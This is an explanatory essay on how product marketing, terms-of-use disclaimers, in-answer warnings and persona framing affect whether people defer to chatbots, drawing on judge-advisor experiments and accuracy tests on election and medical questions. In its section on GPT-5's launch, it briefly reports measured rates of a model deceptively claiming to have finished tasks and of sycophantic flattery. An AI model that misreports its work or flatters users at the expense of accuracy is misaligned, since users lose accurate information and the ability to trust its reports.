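# How product marketing and persona design set users' deference to chatbots

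## What it means to defer to a chatbot, and how it is measured

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn to produce fitting replies from huge collections of text. The replies are often right but sometimes wrong, and a wrong one usually reads as smoothly as a right one. A user defers to a chatbot when they accept a statement because the chatbot made it, without checking it.

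How readily people defer to a chatbot may depend on more than its track record. Companies advertise their chatbots and give each one a persona, a consistent character made up of a name, voice, tone and stated role, such as assistant, expert or companion. Either advertising or a persona might change how many answers people accept without making any answer more accurate. To find out whether this happens, and whether it leaves users worse off, researchers need a way to measure deference. Asking people how much they trust the system is a rather weak measure.

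### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust is an attitude, the user's belief that a system is able, honest or well-meaning. Reliance is behaviour, and a person relies on a chatbot when its answer changes what they decide or do. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank adviser in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). A customer may distrust the adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser but think a particular tip is wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025) that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a system.

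Overreliance means following an answer that is wrong. Deference concerns how the person came to accept the answer, and means accepting it without checking. Someone who looks up what the chatbot told them, finds it confirmed and acts on it has relied on the chatbot without deferring to it. Deference becomes overreliance only when the answer is wrong, and someone who defers to a correct answer has saved the trouble of checking and lost nothing.

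Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, asking people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Such self-reports track behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' reported reliance on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour.

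Reported trust and willingness to take advice do not always match. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found that people who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious reported more trust in it but were no more likely to take its advice. Conversely, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. Satisfaction is not a reliable guide either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on false chatbot answers, describes a car-shopping experiment in which people enjoyed searching with a language model more than searching the ordinary way, even when they chose less accurately with it.

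A company that shows its trust scores went up has not shown that users follow more of its chatbot's advice, let alone that they follow the right advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and reached a similar conclusion, that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Surveys are still useful because they can reach people who will never take part in a laboratory study, but a claim about deference needs evidence of behaviour.

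Even behavioural studies mostly measure reliance rather than deference itself. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, verifying it against another source and relying on it. Nearly all the studies in their review measured reliance, but few directly measured doubt or verification. For instance, a trial of the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" recorded whether medical students took the chatbot's diagnostic advice, but not whether they had doubted or checked it. Inferring deference from reliance is fairly safe where participants had no practical way to check the answer, and less safe otherwise.

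### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard behavioural test comes from psychologists who studied how people use advice from other people. They called the decision-maker the "judge" and the source of advice the "advisor". The judge answers a question alone, then sees the advisor's answer and answers again. The judge can keep the first answer, adopt the advice or settle somewhere between. Researchers compare the two answers to see what changed after the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a design of this type with an AI system as the advisor.

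When the answer is a number, researchers can express the change as the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

Suppose someone estimates that a jar holds 200 sweets. A chatbot says 300, and the person revises the estimate to 260. The weight of advice is (260 − 200) / (300 − 200), or 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. The weight is above 1 if they overshoot the advice and negative if they move away from it. If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

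A weight of 0.6 doesn't show whether the person was wise to revise their estimate from 200 to 260. If the jar holds 300 sweets, the revision cut their error from 100 to 40, but if it holds 200, their first estimate was exactly right and the new one is off by 60. The revision brings them closer only if the jar holds more than 230 sweets, the midpoint between their two estimates.

With questions that offer a choice of options there is no halfway, so researchers count switches instead. A plain count has the same blind spot as the weight of advice, because it lumps together people whom the AI rescued from a mistake and people whom it talked out of a correct answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore sort the disagreements by who was right:

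| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

They use these outcomes to define two rates of appropriate reliance. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. "Relative self-reliance" is the share in which the person keeps their answer, out of those where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. Someone with perfect judgement would score 100% on both, while someone who always follows the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

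Cases where the person and the AI agree from the start are excluded, because they don't show whether the person followed the AI or their own judgment. An older scoring method, used in 10 of the 22 experiments, includes these cases and measures only whether people end up accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. This can make a system look better than it is. If the questions are easy and both the people and the AI get them right, the score for appropriate reliance will be high even if nobody considered the advice.

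Schemmer and colleagues tested their two rates on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advisor was a simple text classifier, not a chatbot. It was right on 86% of reviews overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of the ones participants saw. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision. Among those who saw only the classifier's verdict, the rate of switching to correct advice was 29.59%, and the rate of keeping their own correct answer when the advice was wrong was 71.87%.

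The second figure means that people held firm against wrong advice 71.87% of the time and gave way to it 28.13% of the time, almost the same rate at which they switched to correct advice. They were cautious but showed almost no ability to tell good advice from bad. This casts doubt on the researchers' interpretation that people could often tell when the advice was wrong. A second group, who also saw which words had weighed most in the classifier's verdict, showed some discernment, though not much. They switched to correct advice 38.87% of the time, a rise at the edge of statistical significance, and gave way to wrong advice about 31% of the time.

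Judge-advisor experiments ask participants for their own answer before showing them advice, but people who type a question into ChatGPT have often not formed one. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions involve no independent first judgement. Asking for a first answer may also anchor participants to it, in which case the experiments understate how much advice people accept in ordinary use. The results also need careful reading because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited novices, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one.

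### When more deference helps and when it harms

Suppose a person and a chatbot disagree on 100 two-option questions, so one of them must be right each time. The chatbot is right on 70 and the person on 30. The person cannot tell good advice from bad, so they switch to the chatbot's answer equally often in both sets. At a switch rate of 50%, they gain 35 correct answers from the chatbot and keep 15 of their own, for a total of 50. At 60%, they gain 42 and keep 12, for a total of 54, so more deference improves their accuracy in this example.

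Now let the chatbot be right in only 40 of the 100. A switch rate of 50% again yields 50 correct answers, 20 from the chatbot and 30 from the person. At 60% the figures are 24 and 24, and the total falls to 48. In general, if the chatbot is right in *R* of the 100 disagreements and the person switches in a share *s* of them,

$$\text{correct final answers} = R \cdot s + (100 - R)(1 - s)$$

The total rises with *s* when *R* is above 50 and falls when *R* is below 50. Schoeffer and colleagues prove a matching result for people who see the advice before they have answered. They also show, as a corollary, that a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong will never, on average, do better than the AI alone.

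More deference is harmful, then, only when the chatbot is less accurate than the person on the questions at hand. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out, so whichever is more accurate will be right more often when they disagree. Even if a chatbot has a high overall score of 80%, someone who is right 90% of the time would do worse by deferring to it. If their mistakes are independent, the chatbot will be right in only 8 of every 26 disagreements.

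The hotel reviews provide a check on the rule. Participants who saw only the verdict were right 55.5% of the time on their own, and the classifier was right on 50% of the reviews they saw. They switched in roughly 29% of disagreements, almost regardless of whether the classifier was right. Blind switching at that rate should lower their accuracy by 0.29 × 5.5, or about 1.6 percentage points, and the actual loss was 1.56 points.

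Discernment improves accuracy far more than a change in the overall switch rate does. In the earlier example, where the chatbot is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, a user who scores 80% on both rates of appropriate reliance switches 62 times and ends with 80 correct answers. A user who switched 62 times at random would end with about 55.

A friendly tone or a confident slogan carries no information about which answers are wrong. If it affects deference at all, it probably does so for right and wrong answers alike. Even explanations, which concern the specific answer, can work this way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but this does not prove that people judged the advice better. They overrode wrong advice no more often than before (37.7% of the time with explanations,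 40.0% without), and the effect on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

The arithmetic also gives every error equal weight. A chatbot can improve the average by helping one user gain four points on a pub quiz, and still do serious harm if its error makes another miss the deadline to register to vote.

### Why the question is large now

More than a billion people use AI chatbots. According to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), about half of American adults use them, and about 42% of those users search for information with them. The answers are good enough to make deference tempting. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public broadcaster NPR tested chatbots on false stories from foreign propaganda, and the chatbots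 debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

Chatbots still make errors, even on questions with a definite public answer. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit commissioned a test of seven AI products on questions that voters commonly type into Google. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reported that 13.9% of answers on voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. It also reported that 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

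McQue, who reported these results for NPR, also described NPR's own test, in which four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the nonprofit's test ran through Anthropic's developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a separate test by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, classed 29% of answers to general voting questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% as potentially misleading in a way that could affect someone's ability to vote.

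A voter who doesn't know the registration deadline can look it up in a minute or two, because the election office publishes it. Believing any of these products is usually better than guessing, but compared with looking up the date, deferring to a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten is a poor choice, and deferring to one that is wrong one time in three is reckless. Users also cannot see these error rates while they read an answer.

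People can also rely on a chatbot too little, or rely on the wrong part of what it offers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a young man with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, most often an internet search.

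Working alone from the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

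In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, partly because people left out details that the models needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when a correct condition came up, people often left it out of their final answer. Under-reliance does not fully explain this. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so a user who accepted every suggestion would have had a mostly wrong list. The users' own lists were hardly better, at 38.7% correct. They chose among the suggestions with almost no discernment, much as the readers of hotel reviews did, and one user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

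Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Current models have more medical knowledge and may be better at getting missing details from users. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether real users would do any better with them.

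## What AI companies promise and what their small print says

Users rarely know how often a chatbot makes errors, but they may well have seen its maker describe the product in an advertisement, a launch announcement or the app itself. These descriptions mix different kinds of claims. A performance claim reports something measurable, such as a test score or a drop in errors, and can turn out true or false. General praise, such as "our smartest, fastest, most useful model yet", commits the company to little that anyone could check. A relationship claim presents the product as the user's friend, partner or companion, which doesn't indicate whether its answers are correct.

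OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) mixes careful measurements with loose comparisons. It announced the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, when the model became the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI has since moved on to newer models.

### An expert in anything

OpenAI tested GPT-5 with web search on prompts typical of real ChatGPT use. Its answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-4o, a model it replaced. When GPT-5 took extra time to reason, its answers were about 80% less likely to contain one than those of o3, an earlier reasoning model. These figures help users choose between models, but users deciding whether to check an answer need the error rate itself. A 45% cut could take that rate from 20% to 11% or from 2% to 1.1%.

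OpenAI also disclosed faults in the announcement. In a large sample of conversations representative of real use, it found deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, in 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning answers, down from 4.8% for o3. It wrote that "more work remains to be done". OpenAI also tested for sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. On prompts designed to provoke it, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. Although it had little commercial reason to say so, OpenAI admitted that reducing sycophancy can leave users less satisfied.

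At a briefing before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likened GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to "a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. On the launch livestream, he called GPT-5 "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", Pique Newsmagazine reported.

OpenAI's own figures support part of this. GPT-5 pro, the most capable version, scored 88.4% on GPQA, a set of extremely difficult science questions. But in OpenAI's internal test of professional work in more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics, sales and engineering, GPT-5 matched or beat human experts in "roughly half the cases". The experts presumably did better in the other half. The claim of expertise "in anything" leaves out those cases, and users have no way of knowing whether their own question is one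 of them.

The comparison to an expert matters more than the benchmark scores because people know how to act on it. They usually take an expert's word within the expert's own field, while few know what to do with a score of 88.4% on GPQA. The written announcement promises goodwill as well as expertise, describing something like "chatting with a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence". It also introduces four optional personalities for ChatGPT, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd.

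OpenAI's terms of use ask users not to treat its output as professional advice or as their "sole source of truth", according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*, which compared several companies' terms in April 2026. Asking people to consult a second source is reasonable, and sensible people do the same with human experts. The request not to treat answers as professional advice is harder to reconcile with the promise of an expert "in anything", which would include law and medicine.

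### Health answers that people can trust

OpenAI has made this limit most explicit in medicine. On 7 January 2026 it announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness app data. By the company's count, more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) promises "support that people can trust" and says in the same sentence that the product is meant to support healthcare providers, not replace them. Near the top, it states that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions* found the same limit in the fine print, extended to "any health condition".

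OpenAI states the limit openly in this case, but it is hard to tell what the limit rules out. The announcement invites people to ask about recent test results, diet and exercise. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, noted that the marketing material showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms. Someone who follows ChatGPT's answer to such a question has treated themselves on its advice, however OpenAI describes it.

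A chatbot can explain a lab report or suggest questions for a doctor without diagnosing anything, so Futurism went too far in calling the caveat "ludicrously self-defeating". But a conversation can move from explaining a result to diagnosing the patient within a sentence or two, and the caveat leaves it to the user to notice when this happens.

OpenAI cites feedback from more than 260 physicians as grounds for trust. Over two years, they commented on its models' answers more than 600,000 times. OpenAI also tests the model against criteria that physicians wrote. This work is a good reason to expect better answers than a general chatbot would give without it. But the announcement describes only the effort and gives no figure for how often the answers are wrong. The GPT-5 launch gave users more information about errors, despite its talk of experts.

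### "For entertainment purposes only"

Microsoft's consumer chatbot, Copilot, had a much blunter disclaimer. In the *Microsoft Copilot Terms of Use*, which took effect on 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) welcomes the reader to "your personal AI companion". Much further down, a list of warnings includes "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only", followed by "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice."

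This is hard to take literally, because the rest of the document describes a product for practical use. The terms cover shopping through Copilot. They also cover "Actions", which are tasks that Copilot performs on the user's behalf and for which the user is "solely responsible". The terms tell people to check what they learn from Copilot before they "make decisions or act", which makes sense only if people use Copilot to make decisions.

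One of the other warnings is excellent because, unlike a bare "can make mistakes", it explains why people miss errors. It says users may see answers that "seem convincing but are incomplete, inaccurate, or inappropriate". Unfortunately, it is in a legal document that few users are likely to read.

After the entertainment clause spread on social media in April 2026, Microsoft told Windows Latest (2026) that Copilot was for all kinds of use. In a statement to PCMag, quoted by ITPro, a spokesperson called the phrase "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion in Bing and said Microsoft would change it in the next update.

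The history of the wording only partly supports that explanation. ITPro found that versions going back to 2023 described the services as "for entertainment purposes", but without the word "only". Microsoft added "only" in October 2025, in a revision it said would make the terms "clearer and simpler". That was more than two years after the Bing launch, and Copilot could shop by then.

The clause was still on Microsoft's website on 10 April. Microsoft's *Updates*, a later summary of changes to the company's general services agreement, says that from 30 September 2026 the agreement makes clearer which versions of Copilot it covers. The summary does not mention the entertainment clause, which is in the separate Copilot terms. In November 2026 Microsoft described copilot.com as "AI built to help you get things done".

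Android Authority set the clause beside an advertisement in which Copilot helps with business strategy, and hoped that business customers were not reading the terms. The comparison may be a little unfair, because those terms do not apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid workplace product, unless a particular app or service says that they do. But to work this out, a customer would have to know that Microsoft sells different products called Copilot under different terms.

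Other companies' terms are milder than Microsoft's clause, which ruled out serious use altogether. ITPro quoted Anthropic's warning that Claude's outputs "may not always be accurate", and found that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, uses the same "sole source of truth" wording as OpenAI. A company can give these warnings and still sell a tool for serious work.

### An outside check on Copilot's advertising

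The National Advertising Division has examined advertising for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version. The American advertising industry set up the division in 1971 to review advertisements for truth and accuracy. It recommends changes, and companies decide whether to make them. The division opened the Copilot case as part of its routine monitoring, and had already reviewed advertising for Google's Gemini in 2024.

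In *Case No. 7390* (2025), closed on 30 May, the National Advertising Division assessed Microsoft's advertising for Copilot by its net impression, the overall message it conveys. A company needs evidence for every message a reader could reasonably take from an advertisement, including unintended ones. Microsoft had that evidence for Copilot's basic functions, since its demonstrations showed that Copilot could summarise and draft documents.

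Microsoft also advertised that Copilot could summarise "large amounts of data". The division thought this implied that there were no meaningful limits, but Copilot could summarise at most 80,000 words and rewrite at most 3,000. Microsoft gave these limits on support pages, but the claims did not link to them. The division still let the claims stand, because usage data showed that very few people reached the limits.

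The division was more critical of the word "seamlessly". Copilot could create documents in Word and slides in PowerPoint, but Business Chat, the text chatbot in the same suite, could do neither, and users had to copy its answers across by hand. Because Microsoft called all of them Copilot, the division concluded that customers "would not necessarily understand the differences". It recommended that Microsoft disclose the limitation clearly. The finding concerns features rather than accuracy, but it shows how a shared name can lead people to expect one product to do what they have seen another do.

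Microsoft had also advertised that 67%, 70% and 75% of users "say they are more productive" after increasing periods of use. The figures came from a survey in which 885 business users rated statements on a five-point scale. It measured how productive they felt, and the division noted that people who know Copilot as a productivity tool may be inclined to feel more productive with it. Microsoft argued that people must perceive a benefit before they will use the tool and gain from it. The division found that the exact percentages and periods made the claim sound like an objective result, despite the word "say", and recommended that Microsoft drop it or explain its basis. Trust questionnaires have much the same weakness, because they also rely on what people report feeling.

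During the inquiry, Microsoft permanently withdrew several stronger claims, including "Writing a first draft 43% faster" and a projected return on investment of 112% to 457%. The division did not rule on these claims, so their withdrawal does not prove them false. Microsoft disagreed with some of the division's conclusions but agreed to follow its recommendations.

None of the claims in the case concerned the accuracy of Copilot's answers. The consumer version's small print would still have difficulty meeting the standard that the National Advertising Division applied. Under that standard, a disclosure has to be clear and conspicuous, and it "cannot contradict the main message of the claim". The entertainment clause was neither conspicuous nor consistent with a promise to help people get things done. The division has not ruled on that clause, and courts and regulators apply their own tests.

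### Warnings inside the answer

Companies also put warnings on separate pages, such as the *Transparency Note for Microsoft Copilot*, which describes how Microsoft looks for and manages risks. Someone asking a chatbot about chest pain is unlikely to have that page or the terms of use open. The notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes is easier to see, but it is the same for every question. A warning inside the answer appears with the advice, and the model can tailor it to the question. Several groups of researchers have counted how often medical answers include such a warning.

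*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma et al., 2025) found that the share of answers to medical questions carrying a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Across all years and models, disclaimers were most common in answers about symptoms and their treatment (14.1%) and mental health (12.6%). They were much rarer in answers about emergencies (4.8%) and about drug safety and interactions (2.5%), where a mistake can do harm quickly.

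The trend is less certain than its statistics suggest. The researchers fitted a straight line that falls by 8.1 percentage points a year (R² = 0.944, p = 0.028). Those values match a line fitted to just four yearly averages, and the average for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The more striking result, the near-absence of disclaimers in 2025, does not depend on the line.

A newer study, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), found far more disclaimers. It put 30 questions about low back pain to a range of American and Chinese models. Of the 250 answers to text questions, 82.8% included a health disclaimer, and ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek included one every time. The two studies probably asked different kinds of question and counted different things as a disclaimer, since disclaimers are unlikely to have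 nearly vanished and then returned within a year or so.

An older study shows how much the definition of a disclaimer can matter. *Assessing ChatGPT as a Medical Consultation Assistant for Chronic Hepatitis B* examined answers from ChatGPT-3.5 and found that 61.4% advised the patient to consult a doctor or other health professional. Only 10.8% of answers to questions about clinical practice contained a statement such as "I am not a doctor" or that the model could not diagnose or treat. Researchers who count referrals as disclaimers could therefore report more than five times the disclaimer rate of those who do not.

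Studies also disagree on how often chatbots include disclaimers when answering questions about medical images. In the back-pain study, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell to 28% when the questions included images, and ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert gave none. This result is worrying, but the evidence is thin because each model answered only five such questions. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which tested older models on hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers, 76.8% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's and 60.0% of Claude's. Newer models may have become less cautious about images, or the studies' questions may have been too different to compare.

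A simple count also treats every disclaimer as equally useful, but "go to hospital now" helps someone with a sudden, severe headache much more than "I am not a doctor" does. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* has a better design. It sorted 227 questions from real patients by urgency and graded 908 answers from four models on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice.

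## How names, brands and expert titles shape trust before the first answer

Users already have some idea of what they are talking to before they read a disclaimer in a chatbot's answer. That idea may come from an advertisement, the company's name or a title such as "assistant" or "health coach". Suppose an app introduces its chatbot as a pharmacist. Someone who asks it whether two medicines are safe together expects a pharmacist's knowledge and may read a vague reply as professional caution, whereas the same reply from a "shopping helper" would look like ignorance. If the person later learns how the advice turned out, they adjust their expectations for the next question.

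Psychologists have two rival theories of how expectations affect people's judgment of a product. Assimilation theory predicts that people bend what they see towards what they expected, so a company gains by calling a fallible chatbot an expert. Contrast theory predicts that people notice the gap between what they expected and what they got, so the same label makes the chatbot look worse and disappoints its users.

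### The toddler and the travel professional

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues tested the two theories against each other in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020). American participants planned a holiday by text with what they believed was a chatbot. Four groups first read that it was "modeled after" a character, with a different character for each group, and a fifth group read no description. Other people had already rated the characters for competence and warmth. The "trained professional travel assistant" scored high on both, and the "inexperienced teenager" scored low on both. The "shrewd travel executive" was rated competent but cold, and the "toddler" warm but incompetent.

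The chatbot was really one of five customer-support workers, who typed replies using a database of flights and hotels. The workers didn't know which description the participant had read. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected they were talking to a human and analysed the other 140.

The descriptions set expectations much as intended. On a five-point scale of how usable the bot would be, people expecting the professional or the executive averaged 3.10, and people expecting the toddler or the teenager averaged 2.41. People who had read no description averaged 2.99, so they expected almost as much as those told to expect a professional or an executive. After the task, the order reversed. The bots described as less competent scored 4.02 for usability, and those described as more competent scored 3.58. People were also more willing to keep using the service with the less competent characters,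 at 4.25 against 3.42.

Khadpe and colleagues read this as support for contrast theory, with people less forgiving of mistakes by a supposed professional. Their figures suggest a milder effect. Even the people who expected high competence rated the bot better afterwards than before (3.58 against 3.10), so on average it did not disappoint them. They were less pleasantly surprised than people who had expected the competence of a toddler and found the bot to be a capable travel agent.

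In a second experiment, with about 120 people, the researchers added a middle schooler, a young student and a recent graduate to the toddler and the professional. Willingness to go on using the bot averaged 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for the young student and 3.35 for the professional. Only the toddler stood out, and the other four characters did not differ significantly from one another. Companies do not sell chatbots as toddlers, so their realistic choice, between something like "assistant" and "expert", falls in the range where the experiment found no significant differences.

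A third group of 80 people only read a description and said how likely they were to try the system. Their interest averaged 2.95 for the competent characters and 1.5 for the others. A company that wants new users therefore has good reason to promise competence, and these experiments show little sign that the promise hurts it later, except in comparison with describing the system as a toddler. Makers of real chatbots had apparently reached the same view. When Khadpe and colleagues had people rate the published descriptions of five social chatbots, including Replika and Woebot, the competence scores fell between those of the recent graduate and the trained professional.

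Participants said whether they would use the bot again, but none of these results measure deference. The bot's failures were also obvious, because the workers apologised whenever the database held no answer. A chatbot that confidently states a wrong date gives no such sign. Contrast depends on users noticing that the bot falls short of their expectations. If they miss its errors, nothing corrects those expectations, and assimilation should be the stronger effect.

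### A chatbot that cares

A later experiment supports this reading. Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, introduced the same mental-health chatbot in three ways, telling each user that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. The chatbot ran on the language model GPT-3 for 160 users, while another 150 used ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

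*Influencing human–AI interaction* reports in its supplement that people who were told a GPT-3 chatbot was "caring" rated its trustworthiness at 5.13 out of 7, compared with 4.59 among those told it had no motives and 3.81 among those told it was "manipulative". The first group also rated its mental-health advice as more effective, at 4.52, compared with 3.65 and 3.58 respectively. With ELIZA, the introduction made no significant difference, and every group rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at about 2.

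ELIZA's users strongly agreed that it often said things that did not make sense, with averages above 6 out of 7 in every group. GPT-3's users averaged below 3 on the same item. An introduction seems to influence people's judgement as long as the product's behaviour does not obviously contradict it. If so, introductions probably matter more as chatbots become more fluent, because the remaining errors are harder to see. Current models make far fewer obvious errors than GPT-3 did.

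People were more willing to believe that the chatbot had good motives than bad ones. Most of those who were told that it cared came to think so, according to MIT News. Only 24% of those who were told that it wanted to manipulate them into buying its service came to see it as malicious, Axios reported in *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023). The warning may still have lowered trust, since this group's average trust was the lowest of the three. The study measured what people thought of the chatbot but didn't test whether they would act on its advice.

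Other researchers have tested the label "AI" on its own by applying it to systems that do nothing. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), researchers told participants that an AI would analyse their webcam image and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them. These participants rated their own performance higher than people who expected no help did, but their error rate did not differ significantly. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) found that people performed better and responded faster with a sham AI, even when told it would make them do worse.

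A newer study, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), used a standard test of how well people point at targets with an input device. A claim of AI support raised participants' expectations but changed neither their measured performance nor their opinion of the device afterwards. All three studies concern people's perceived or actual performance, so they bear only indirectly on whether people believe an answer. Still, the pointing study is a reason not to assume that whatever raises expectations also changes behaviour.

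### Companion, machine or tool

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs and behaviour. They made three videos about language models, each under five minutes long, with the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. In the middle section, the "machine" video explained how the models produce text, the "tool" video explained which tasks they suit, and the "companion" video presented them as possible social partners with intentions of their own.

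In November 2024, 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated on a seven-point scale how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings rose by about half a point for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but did not change for physical capacities such as feeling tired. The effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what it told them.

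Seeing more of a mind in the models did not make people trust them more. Viewers of the tool video reported the highest trust in the models' output, at 4.77, and viewers of the companion video the lowest, at 4.31. In the survey by Colombatto and colleagues, however, people who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious also trusted it more. Both results can be true, because people who already like ChatGPT may credit it with a mind and trust it too, without either belief causing the other. Viewers also learn much more about whether a model's answers are right from a video about what it does well than from one that calls it a companion.

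The second experiment, in August 2025, tested whether the videos changed how people used answers. After watching, 604 new participants received eight difficult factual questions, each with two options and a prepared answer from a fictitious model called Theta. Half the answers were correct, and half contradicted themselves, including both correct and incorrect ones. For example, participants read in one answer that divers could visit the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities had banned diving there.

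The videos made almost no difference to overall agreement with Theta:

| Video | Final answers that agreed with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

The margins of error are about five percentage points either way, so a modest effect could have gone undetected, though not a large one. Agreement is also a rough measure of reliance, because participants gave no answer of their own before seeing Theta's, and a person guessing on a two-option question would agree half the time.

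Participants could not tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. They agreed with 71% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, a difference that may be due to chance. But they did notice contradictions. Agreement fell from 85% for consistent answers to 62% for self-contradictory ones, and the drop was larger among viewers of the machine video, from 87% to 57%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant. That is plausible, but the extra suspicion could hardly have improved accuracy in this experiment, because half of the self-contradictory answers were correct. Rejecting one was as likely to lose a right answer as to avoid a wrong one. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is a better sign of an error, so the machine video might help more there.

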